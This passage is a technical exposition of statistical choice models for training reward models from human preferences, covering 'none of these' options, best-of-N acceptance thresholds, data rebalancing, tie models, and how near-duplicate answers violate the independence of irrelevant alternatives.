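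Because rewards are measured relative to each prompt's own bar, an application can use one acceptance threshold for all prompts. A shared threshold would be meaningless in a Bradley-Terry model, where each prompt's rewards include an arbitrary constant. A threshold of zero is lenient, since people accept an answer with a reward of 0 only half the time when they see it alone. For 90% acceptance, the threshold should be at least $\log 9 = 2.20$.

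The wording of the "none of these" option also affects where zero falls on the reward scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators were told to answer "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that looking for a winner was pointless. If that option sets the zero, a response with a small positive reward could still be poor. An option worded "I would not send any of these to a customer" would put the zero much higher.

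People who reject every option may also have a specific alternative in mind. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences from stated preference* finds that respondents who can answer "no purchase" may be thinking of real products that the survey left out, and that ignoring these products can noticeably bias the estimates. Similarly, someone who rejects four chatbot answers may be planning to use a search engine. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) recommends modeling an alternative separately from the outside option if its appeal differs greatly from that of the other alternatives grouped there, or if it is available in only some of the choice situations. By this rule, "try again" should have its own button if only some annotators can ask for a new set of answers.

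When someone answers "none of these", the answer doesn't show which of the rejected responses was better. Picking one response also leaves out whether the others were acceptable, and many acceptable responses can go unrecorded this way. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 20 people rated responses separately as acceptable or not. There were 107 prompts with three responses each, and three people rated each response. Of the 963 ratings, 625 were "acceptable". If people had instead picked one response or none for each prompt they rated, they would have recorded at most 321 acceptances and missed at least 304.

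Market researchers often recover the first loss by asking two questions, "Which is best?" and then "Is it good enough?". With Gumbel noise, which option has the greatest appeal is independent of how great that appeal is. The likelihood of the two replies is therefore a forced-choice probability multiplied by a probability of acceptance:

$$P(i \text{ best, accepted}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{S} \cdot \frac{S}{1 + S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j \in C} e^{r_j} .$$

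The second factor is the same whichever answer came first, so people who see the same set should accept a surprise winner as often as the favourite. The analyst can check this quickly, and if people accept the favourite much more often, the model is wrong.

### Catching bad answers in best-of-N sampling

Rho and Lee wanted to use the zero in best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If all $N$ answers are bad, the system returns a bad one. Generating more answers can make this worse. Suppose every answer to a hard prompt is unacceptable, but errors in the reward model give each a 1% chance of scoring above zero. The best of 32 answers then scores above zero more than a quarter of the time.

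Rho and Lee tested this with IMDB film reviews. They trained Gemma 3, a language model with 270 million parameters, to continue reviews in a positive tone, then had it generate two responses to each of 12,000 negative reviews. They used a sentiment model to simulate the annotators. The true reward of a response was the model's probability that it was positive, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and the true reward of "none" was 0. To simulate each choice, they added Gumbel noise to all three rewards and recorded the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and kept 2,000 for evaluation.

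As $N$ rose from 1 to 32, the average true reward of the selected responses increased, but the number of false acceptances also rose, from 104 to 210. A false acceptance is a selected response that the reward model scores above zero even though its true reward is below zero.

To reduce them, Rho and Lee raised the acceptance threshold as more responses came in. They generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and classed a prompt as hard if a statistical test showed that fewer than 5% of its responses were likely to be acceptable. With $F$ for the distribution of estimated rewards on the hard prompts, the threshold $\tau_N$ solves

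$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0) .$$

The left side is the probability that the best of $N$ responses falls below the threshold, so the best of $N$ passes no more often than a single response would pass a threshold of zero. If 98% of single responses score below zero, only about one response in 800 should exceed the threshold for $N = 16$. The system generated 16 responses and stopped if the best one passed a threshold of 0.599. Otherwise it generated 16 more and applied a threshold of 0.748 to the best of all 32.

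| Outcome for the best response | One batch of 32, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, system accepts | 1,539 | 1,510 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable, system accepts | 210 | 225 | 63 |
| Unacceptable, system rejects | 177 | 192 | 336 |
| Acceptable, system rejects | 74 | 73 | 548 |

False acceptances fell by 70%, from 210 to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The cost is in the last row. The system wrongly rejected 548 acceptable responses, up from 74. Rho and Lee suggest passing rejected queries to a human agent in customer service. Here the agent would receive 884 queries instead of 251, and for 62% of them the system already had an acceptable answer. (Each column adds up to 2,000, although the paper mentions 1,000 test prompts.)

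The middle column shows that the reduction came from the higher thresholds. With two batches and a threshold of zero, there were 225 false acceptances, slightly more than with a single batch. That version was faster because it often stopped after 16 responses, which cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. Rho and Lee did not try raised thresholds on a reward model trained without the "none" answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the "none" answer contributed.

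The simulation also favoured the model. It used no human labels, and the noise in the simulated choices had exactly the distribution that the formula assumes. "None" had the same true reward for every prompt, so the experiment never tested a threshold that varies between prompts. Every record contained two responses, so the experiment didn't test choice sets of varying size either, although the likelihood allows for them.

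### Why rejections depend on the size of the set

The formula makes a strong prediction about how often people reject sets of different sizes. Suppose every answer has a reward of −0.5, so that $e^{r} = 0.607$. The predicted probability of rejecting all $J$ answers is then $1/(1 + 0.607J)$. It falls quickly as $J$ grows because each added answer has its own noise, which gives the person another chance to find one appealing.

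If the answers are nearly the same, however, someone who dislikes one will dislike them all. If they were identical, the rejection rate would stay at 62% no matter how many there were. The last column of the table shows the reward that maximum likelihood would then estimate from sets of each size.

| Answers shown | Predicted rejection rate | Rejection rate if the answers are identical | Estimated reward if they are identical |
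|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | −0.50 |
| 4 | 29% | 62% | −1.89 |
| 16 | 9% | 62% | −3.27 |

The same answer would look much worse in a large set than on its own. A dataset that mixes set sizes would give a value somewhere in between, so the acceptance threshold would be wrong for most set sizes.

Sawtooth Software, which makes programs for market research surveys about product choices, warns that the predicted share of "None" should be right only when a simulation has as many products as the survey questions had. It attributes this problem to IIA and says it is worst when one logit model describes all respondents. With a separate model for each respondent, the share stays approximately correct over a reasonable range of product counts.

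Studies of real people give no general rule for correcting the formula. In environmental economics, the outside option is usually to keep things as they are. Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues, in *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments*, found that people chose it less often when they saw more alternatives. The logit also predicts a drop, but one of a specific size. Larger sets can also have the opposite effect, because some people avoid a difficult decision by rejecting everything.

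Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, asked residents of New South Wales about restoring a wetland. Three versions of the survey offered one, two or three plans, plus the option of no change. The estimated preferences differed between the versions, but willingness to pay did not differ significantly. However, the published version of the paper, *Effects of the number of alternatives in public good discrete choice experiments*, reports that the results from questions with one plan did not agree with those from questions with two or three.

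A team can measure the effect in its own data by giving "none" a separate reward $c_J$ for each set size $J$ and fixing $c_1$ at 0. The estimated $c_J$ should be close to 0 if the answers include no near-duplicates, and would be $\log J$ if the answers were identical, or 1.39 for sets of four. The estimates are trustworthy only if the team varied the set size at random. The $c_J$ change only the probability of rejection, so the model still assumes IIA among the answers. Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek (2008) list three models for "no choice" responses, including a nested logit, which can treat the real options as more similar to one another than to "none".

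### Rebalancing the data

Rejections are often rare, and machine learning engineers are used to balancing rare classes. Suppose people rejected both responses in 100 of 1,000 records. To raise rejections to a third of the data, an engineer keeps all 100 of those records and a random 200 of the other 900. The fitted rewards are then too low.

Let $k_0$ be the probability of keeping a record in which the person chose "none", and $k_1$ the probability of keeping any other record. Among the records that remain, the probability that the person chose answer $i$ is

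$$P'(i \mid C) = \frac{k_1 e^{r_i}}{k_0 + k_1 \sum_{j \in C} e^{r_j}} .$$

The log-odds of $i$ over "none" are now $r_i + \log(k_1/k_0)$. Here $k_1/k_0 = 200/900$, so every reward shifts by −1.50 and the gaps between answers stay the same. An answer with a true reward of 1, which 73% of people would accept on its own, gets a reward of −0.50, and the model predicts that 38% would accept it.

Rho and Lee's advice never to rebalance is too strict, because the shift is known and easy to undo. The engineer can add 1.50 to every reward after training, or fix the reward of "none" at $\log(k_0/k_1) = 1.50$ during training and return it to 0 afterwards. *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) calls it a well-known result that ignoring such sampling in a multinomial logit biases only the constants. Hosek's *An introduction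 to estimation with choice-based sample data* (1979) had already described this result.

Rho and Lee cite *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (Manski and Lerman, 1977) for the bias, but that paper also provides a correction, which weights each record by the population share of the chosen answer divided by its share in the sample. According to the documentation of choicer, an R package, maximising the weighted log-likelihood recovers the population parameters. In the example, a rejection gets a weight of $0.10/0.333 = 0.3$ and a choice of either response gets $0.45/0.333 = 1.35$. The weights restore the original balance on average, so this method doesn't depend on the logit formula. Weighting makes the estimates noisier, and the analyst needs sandwich standard errors.

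The simple shift depends on the formula. Bierlaire and colleagues simulated 507,600 travellers in Switzerland whose choices followed a nested logit. Only 13.4% of them took the ordinary train, but the researchers drew samples in which 60% did. The standard estimator, which ignores the sampling, got most of the parameters significantly wrong, including ones that were not constants. A new estimator that also learned the sampling shift from the data got all but one constant right.

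Both corrections also require that the chance of keeping a record depend only on things the team has recorded. Keeping records for medical and cooking prompts at different rates causes no trouble if the team applies a separate shift or set of weights to each group. If reviewers threw out rejections they found unreasonable, nobody knows the rates, and neither method works.

When the rates are known, rebalancing can save a lot of computing. For example, a team whose product log has a million choices and 10,000 rejections can estimate the zero point well without using all the choices. The team should still report the original rejection rate, which Rho and Lee treat as a measure of the policy. A very high rate means the policy needs work before anyone fits another reward model. If the rate is close to zero, a plain Bradley-Terry model may be enough.

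### No preference is a different answer

A single button for "none" and "no preference" would mix two opposite judgements, because someone who finds two answers equally good has no reason to reject them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues did not let annotators call the responses equally good, so that they would look harder for differences instead of avoiding a choice.

If people may declare ties, the model has to say when they do so. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two classic models in terms of rewards. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that people cannot perceive small differences and call a tie whenever the noisy appeal of two options differs by less than a threshold $\alpha$. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$,

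$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \sigma(r_i - r_j - \alpha), \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \sigma(r_j - r_i - \alpha),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model of 1970 instead treats the tie as a third option whose strength is proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j} + 2\nu e^{(r_i + r_j)/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{(r_i + r_j)/2}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j} + 2\nu e^{(r_i + r_j)/2}} .$$

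Under the Rao-Kupper model, discarding ties exaggerates the reward gaps, as in the InstructGPT example. Under Davidson's model, the odds of $i$ over $j$ are still $e^{r_i - r_j}$, so the records left after discarding ties give the right gap. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that the Rao-Kupper model doesn't separate whether there is a tie from who wins. The table compares the models for a true gap of 1, with $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that equally good answers tie half the time in both.

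| Model | Better answer wins | Worse answer wins | Tie | Estimated gap without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 0.475 | 0.109 | 0.415 | 1.47 |
| Davidson | 0.387 | 0.143 | 0.470 | 1.00 |

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in a method that trains a policy directly on pairs. Adding near-equal pairs made the policies worse when the method treated one answer as the clear winner, but not when it used either tie model. They identified the near-equal pairs with an automatic quality score or a trained model, so the result doesn't show which tie model better describes people's ties.

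Real ties may depend more on the prompt than on the rewards. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the difference between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it found a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the margin of victory across pairs of models. But the figures for each pair average hundreds of votes, so a weak effect on single votes can still produce a strong correlation. Both findings concern ratings of whole models, which are a poor guide to the gap between two particular answers. An analyst who fits a tie model could let $\nu$ vary with the prompt.

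Ties cannot replace the "none" button, because both tie models depend only on the difference between rewards, so two excellent answers are as likely to tie as two terrible ones with the same difference in reward. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends Davidson's model to sets of any size, and its probabilities also depend only on differences between rewards. A tie between $t$ options has a strength of $\delta_t$ times the exponential of their average reward, where $\delta_t$ sets how common such ties are.

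To allow both ties and "none", the analyst can add 1 to the denominator of Davidson's model to represent "none". With $\nu = 0.5$, people would then call two answers with rewards of 2 a tie 32% of the time and reject both 4% of the time. If both rewards were −2, people would call a tie 10% of the time and reject both 71% of the time.

A person may also be unable to choose because each option is better in a different way, for example when one is faster and the other safer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats this inability to choose as a separate answer and uses it to infer several rewards per option. The paper notes that projects usually discard records of such answers.

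Wang and colleagues discarded the "neither" labels of *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Under IIA, this leaves the estimated reward differences between responses unbiased, but it loses the only information about where the reward's zero lies. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), removed every sample that even one of its three to five annotators had marked "neither". If each annotator independently rejects a given pair with a probability of 10%, this rule removes the pair 27% of the time with three annotators and 41% with five. Pairs of bad responses are the most likely to be removed, so the reward model gets little training in ranking them.

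Another cleaning step in *HelpSteer2-Preference* does affect the gaps. Annotators scored each preference from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"), with opposite signs for the two responses. The team averaged the three most similar scores, rounded the result, and dropped the 22% of samples that came out at zero. A sample with two votes of 1 and one of −1 is dropped, because its average of 0.33 rounds to zero. If all preferences are slight, only unanimous samples remain, and a true gap of 1 looks like a gap of 3.

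Teams that use AI judges instead of people should check how often the judges reject every option. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), no model chose "none of the above" when a correct option existed. When no option was correct, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59% and a Claude 4.5 model 3%. A judge that rarely rejects sets of bad options makes every estimated reward too high, and an application with a threshold of zero would show users answers that people would have rejected.

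## How similar options distort the estimate

Near-duplicates affect the rejection rate, and they can also change the estimated reward gap between two answers or even reverse which one has the higher estimated reward. This happens because under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a new option takes the same proportion of choices from every other option, however closely it resembles one of them.

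*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a system that guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get 50% of the choices. If "feline" is added as a third guess, the multinomial logit with equal rewards gives each word a third, and the share of "dog" falls from 50% to 33%. But a synonym for "cat" gives dog lovers no reason to switch, so a more plausible result is 50% for "dog" and 25% for each of the other two. The odds of "dog" over "cat" then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which IIA rules out.

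The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using as options a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, list later experiments that found this "similarity effect" and other departures from IIA. They add that analysts mostly keep using the logit because it is easy to work with.

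Language models often produce near-duplicates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas, each of which can appear in many wordings, orders and lengths. The number of versions of an idea that the annotator sees depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people like.

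### How the less popular answer gets the higher reward

Suppose there are two types of answer. Type 1 appeals to 60% of people and type 2 to the other 40%. Everyone picks an answer of the type they like, choosing at random if there are several of that type. Xu and colleagues call this a dichotomy model.

If a choice set contains two type 1 answers and one type 2 answer, the 60% of people who prefer type 1 split their choices evenly, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The multinomial logit can match these shares exactly, but only by giving the type 2 answer a reward $\log(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.29$ higher than that of either type 1 answer. The reward model therefore favours type 2 even though most people prefer type 1.

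With $p$ for the share of people who like type 1, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the number of answers of each type, the estimated gap in favour of type 1 is

$$r_1 - r_2 = \log \frac{p}{1-p} - \log \frac{m_1}{m_2} .$$

| Answers shown | Share of each type 1 answer | Share of each type 2 answer | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each type | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Two of type 1, one of type 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.29 |
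| Three of type 1, one of type 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| Two of each type | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Duplicates do not distort the estimated gap when both types have the same number of them. In every row the fitted probabilities equal the true ones, so the loss on records of the same kind does not reveal any error in the gap.

If the records differ in size, the estimate depends on the mix. Take equal numbers of pairs with one answer of each type and of triples with two type 1 answers. Writing $u = e^{r_1 - r_2}$, the gradient is zero when the predicted type 1 shares add up to the observed ones:

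$$\frac{u}{1+u} + \frac{2u}{1+2u} = 0.6 + 0.6 .$$

The solution is $u = 1.074$, a gap of 0.07. The pairs alone would give 0.41 and the triples alone −0.29. The gap becomes negative when triples make up more than 60% of the records, so adding triples could reverse the model's ranking of the two types even if nobody's preferences changed. The fitted model also underestimates how often people choose type 1 in the pairs (52%) and overestimates it in the triples (68%), when the true figure is 60% in both.

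Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise ones might be more robust, but pairing the winner with each rejected answer doesn't help here. In the triple, a type 1 supporter contributes one pair in which type 1 beats type 2, while a type 2 supporter contributes two pairs in which type 2 beats type 1. The estimated gap is still $\log(0.6/0.8) = -0.29$.

A full ranking avoids the reversal. Type 1 supporters rank every type 1 answer above every type 2 answer, and type 2 supporters do the opposite. Splitting these rankings into all their pairs gives a gap of 0.41, the same as when people compare pairs directly, whichever type has the duplicate. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood gives 0.69 if type 1 has the duplicate and 0.20 if type 2 has it. The full likelihood is therefore a weaker default when rankings contain many near-duplicates.

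### How much support an answer needs

In practice the numbers of type 1 and type 2 answers vary from record to record, because a language model generates the options. Suppose each set has $K$ answers, drawn independently, and that the generator produces type 1 with probability $\zeta$. Proposition 4 of Xu and colleagues says that for $K \ge 3$, the trained policy ends up producing only type 2 answers as the data grow if the share of people who like type 1 is below

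$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K} .$$

$F(\zeta)$ is the average share of type 1 answers in the sets that contain both types. Sets with only one type provide no information about the reward gap between the types. If the two types had equal rewards, the logit model would predict that people choose type 1 in proportion to its share of the options. When people choose it less often than that, the gradient pushes its estimated reward below that of type 2.

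| Answers in each set | Support type 1 needs if the generator produces it 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.75 |

For pairs, the threshold is 0.5 for any generator, because a mixed pair always has one answer of each type. For larger sets, the threshold rises as the generator gets better at producing the popular type. A team that collects new choices among an improved policy's answers can therefore make the problem worse.

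Xu and colleagues ran simulations with 60% support and an 80% generator. With pairs, the policy learned to produce type 1 answers, and with larger sets it learned to produce type 2. Sets of three lie exactly on the threshold at these values, so the proposition covers only sets of four or more. The policy switched almost completely because their training objective gives the reward more weight as the number of records grows, so the penalty for leaving the original model eventually stops mattering. The damage is smaller with a fixed penalty. For sets of four, the estimated gap is −0.30, so a policy trained with $\beta = 1$ would produce type 1 answers 75% of the time instead of 80%, and one trained with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce them 17% of the time.

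Pairwise comparisons no longer avoid the distortion if the reward is tied to how probable an answer is. In inclusive learning, which aims for a policy that reflects the range of people's preferences, a message's reward is its log-probability. Suppose there are 10 equivalent ways to write the type 1 answer and 100 ways to write the type 2 answer. Pairwise choices make each type 1 message 1.5 times as probable as each type 2 message. But there are ten times as many type 2 messages, so without a penalty the policy produces type 1 only $15/115 = 13\%$ of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, since a long answer can be worded in more ways.

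### An experiment with a real reward model

Xu and colleagues also tested the prediction on a neural reward model, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer, while GPT-4 added some background. One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from each model. The other had 800 sets of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

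The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. In 70% of cases, they told it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more, and in the other 30%, as someone who wanted a concise answer. It picked an answer written by GPT-4 about 70% of the time with both set sizes, which contradicts IIA. They then fitted a reward model built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

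The reward model predicted the choice in about 70% of the test pairs when it was trained on pairs, but in less than half of them when it was trained on sets of four. After training on sets of four, it also tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher than GPT-4's. The formula predicts this because the three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices, or 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%, which implies a gap of −0.25.

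The experiment shows that a large network trained on realistic text can make the same error as the two-parameter model. It gives little evidence of how often this happens. Xu and colleagues report results for one prompt, although they say others gave similar results. No person made any of the choices, and the ratio was always three to one. With two answers from each model, the same formula would have put GPT-4 ahead by 0.85, the same lead that pairs give.

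### Why pairs are not immune

Duplicates cannot split the vote when people compare only two answers at a time, but a dataset of these comparisons can still contain many versions of one answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that these extra versions can change the usual regularised maximum likelihood estimate, even with unlimited data.

Their proof uses three answers and three groups of people. Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, but the groups have different rewards. The table gives the strengths, $e^r$.

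| Group | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of people | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% of people | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 30% of people | 1 | 100 | 10 |

The population as a whole chooses a over b 64% of the time, b over c 64%, and c over a 55%. No single reward function can reproduce this cycle, so the estimate has to be a compromise.

When rewards are fitted by maximum likelihood, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair appears equally often, answers with a higher average win rate therefore get higher rewards. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is the same ranking the Borda count, a voting rule, produces. Adding duplicate candidates can change the result of a Borda count.

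Next we add an exact copy of c, called c′, and again compare every pair equally often. The rewards below are unpenalized maximum likelihood estimates, shifted to sum to zero across all the answers.

| Answer | Win rate without c′ | Reward without c′ | Win rate with c′ | Reward with c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 54.5% | 0.12 | 51.4% | 0.04 |
| b | 50.0% | 0.00 | 54.6% | 0.14 |
| c | 45.5% | −0.12 | 47.0% | −0.09 |

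Answer b overtakes a, although nobody's opinion of either has changed. The copy doubles the number of comparisons with c, which b usually wins and a usually loses.

If one reward function fitted all the pairs, the extra comparisons would agree with the others and the estimate would stay the same. This happens in the dichotomy model, where mixed pairs always split 60 to 40 and pairs of the same type split 50 to 50. Near-duplicates in pairwise data give some comparisons more weight, which changes the estimate only when people's tastes differ in ways that no single reward function can represent.

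An option can have this effect without being a duplicate. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a policy trained on choices between options R and B almost always produced B, the majority's favourite. When the data also included a third option, G, the policy almost always produced R. The paper calls this a violation of IIA, using the term as voting theory does, to mean that the group's preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Luce's IIA concerns the odds between options within a choice set, and every fitted Bradley-Terry model satisfies it.

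### Giving near-duplicates less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space, for example by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The weight $w_i$ of answer $i$ is the fraction of the space that is closer to answer $i$ than to any other answer in the data.

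In one example, three answers lie at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-duplicate of the third answer is added at (0.9, 1), the third answer's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-duplicate gets 0.395, for a total of 0.42. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. With $p_{ij}$ for the share of people who prefer $i$ to $j$, the weighted loss is

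$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j\, p_{ij} \log \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i w_i r_i^2 .$$

In the example with the cycle, if a, b and c start with equal weights and c′ takes half of c's weight, the two copies together count as much as c did alone, and a regains its lead over b.

Procaccia and colleagues prove a guarantee for near-duplicates as well as exact copies. For any tolerance $\delta$, there is a distance $\epsilon$ such that adding an answer within $\epsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing answer's estimated reward by more than $\delta$. The estimated rewards of the two similar answers also differ by at most $\delta$. The proof requires that people's rewards change only gradually with distance, that each answer's estimated reward can be set independently, and that the data show the true win rate for every pair.

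Real preference data rarely meet the last condition, so the researchers also ran a case study in which each text appeared in only one comparison. GPT-4o mini wrote short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. It also simulated three kinds of annotator, whose preferences followed the same cyclic pattern as in the proof. A second dataset added a fourth focus, restaurants, as a near-duplicate of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

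Adding the restaurant texts changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under ordinary maximum likelihood. With the weighted version, the averages stayed roughly the same and romance still had the highest. The researchers averaged over 20 training runs, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation. But they designed the population to produce this failure, and they acknowledge that the study does not show how common near-duplicates are or how much harm they do in practice.

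The method depends on a good measure of similarity. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the guarantee holds only for a fixed geometry, so the designer has to decide when two answers count as close instead of finding duplicates. Two programs that differ only by a fatal bug are again a problem, because the weighted loss would treat them as redundant and give little weight to a comparison that is important for training a reward model.

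The choice of space matters too. In the Paris study, the researchers estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points from a cube with up to 1,500 dimensions and finding the text nearest to each. Most points in such a cube correspond to no sensible description of Paris. Romance still ranked first when they used a second space, closer to the actual texts, which is reassuring for this dataset. A simpler method is to group similar answers into clusters and give each cluster the same total weight, though the analyst must still choose the clusters.

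Weighting records does not correct the reversal in larger choice sets. If every record shows two type 1 answers and one type 2 answer, the shares remain 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 whatever weight each record gets. The analyst has to either change the choice formula, as in the nested logit and other models that account for similarity between options, or avoid showing near-duplicates together.

### Testing whether IIA holds

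The most direct test is to fit the reward model on pairs and use it to predict choices from larger sets. In the dichotomy example, the pairs give a gap of 0.41. The logit then predicts that 75% of people will choose type 1 in a triple with two type 1 answers, but only 60% do. With 100 pairs and 100 triples, the two estimated gaps differ by about 2.4 standard errors. Smaller violations take far more data to detect. According to Seshadri and Ugander, Luce estimated that a careful comparison of the odds in a set of two and a set of three would take thousands of choices.

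As in a pilot study of noise, the team should assign set sizes at random and draw all the sets from the same pool of answers. Reporting prediction errors separately for sets with and without near-duplicates also helps. If people choose more carelessly from large sets, the gaps shrink in both groups. If similarity is the cause, the errors should be concentrated in the sets with near-duplicates, where the model predicts too many choices for the duplicated answer.

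Economists more often use a test from Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*. The analyst fits the model to all the data, then removes an option from every choice set, drops the records in which somebody chose it, and fits the model again. Under IIA, both fits estimate the same parameters. With $\hat\theta_C$ for the estimates from the full sets and $\hat\theta_A$ for those from the reduced sets, the test statistic is

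$$T = (\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_C)^\top \big[\operatorname{cov}(\hat\theta_A) - \operatorname{cov}(\hat\theta_C)\big]^{-1} (\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_C) .$$

If the model is right, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, usually with as many degrees of freedom as parameters compared.

Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. Removing the "no dryer" option almost tripled the estimated effect of operating cost. $T$ was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, above the 1% critical value of 16.8. They warn that a rejection can also mean that the model has the wrong explanatory variables. For a reward model, a missing feature such as tone could also cause a rejection.

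The test has performed poorly. Hausman and McFadden sometimes got a negative $T$, which is impossible for a chi-squared variable. This can happen because the estimated difference between the covariance matrices need not be positive in a finite sample. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations in which the test often rejected IIA for data that satisfied it, even in very large samples, and often missed real violations. Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, also found that tests of this kind had the wrong error rate in fairly large samples.

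Fok and Paap propose an alternative test that does not require the analyst to decide which option to remove. For each pair of options, the test uses the people who chose one of the two, and it checks whether a single set of parameters can explain all these pairwise choices. In simulations with four options and between 400 and 10,000 choices, it had an accurate error rate and was generally the best at detecting violations.

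Tests that remove options can miss the reversal. Suppose all records are triples with two type 1 answers and one type 2 answer. Removing one of the type 1 answers leaves shares of 0.3 for the other type 1 answer and 0.4 for the type 2 answer, so the estimated gap is still −0.29. In the equal mix of pairs and triples, removing the duplicate moves the gap only from 0.07 to 0.12, which is about one standard error with 100 records of each size. Comparing the estimates from pairs and triples is much more sensitive because the reversal appears as a difference between them.

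Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number of choices a test needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the square root of the total size of all the choice sets it covers. For 40 answers, this square root is about 4.7 million if the test covers every possible set, and about 177 if it covers only pairs and triples. A team should therefore test only the set sizes it uses. Because most answers appear only once, the test also has to rely on features that answers share, such as length or the model that wrote them.

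A team can also insert duplicates on purpose, showing one random group of people answers A and B, and another group A, B and a paraphrase of A. If A and B are the basil answers with rewards of 2 and 1, B gets 27% of the choices in the first group. In the second group, B's share should fall to 16% if IIA holds, but stay at 27% if people treat the paraphrase as the same answer as A. With 200 people in each group, these predictions are nearly three standard errors apart.

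The result also measures how similar the two versions are. If B's share in the second group is $s$, the two versions of A count as

$$m = \frac{1-s}{s}\, e^{-(r_A - r_B)}$$

options, where the first group's choices supply the gap $r_A - r_B$. A value of 2 agrees with IIA, and 1 means that people see a pure duplicate. If B gets 20%, $m$ is about 1.5.

Adding duplicates to the training data tests the estimator in a similar way, and the Paris study can serve as a template. The team trains the reward model several times with the extra paraphrases and several times without them, then compares the differences in reward between answers that have no paraphrase. If these differences vary more between the two datasets than between runs on the same dataset, the reward model depends on how many versions of an answer the dataset contains.

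## Choice models that allow for similarity, differing tastes and context

A team that cannot keep near-duplicates out of its choice sets can change the formula that links rewards to choices. Bhat, Eluru and Copperman, in *Flexible Model Structures for Discrete Choice Analysis*, trace IIA to the plain logit's assumptions that every option has independent noise of the same size and that everyone weighs an option's features alike. Nested logit and probit models let similar options share noise, and mixed logit lets tastes differ between people. Context-dependent models let an option's appeal depend on the other options shown.

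### Nested logit

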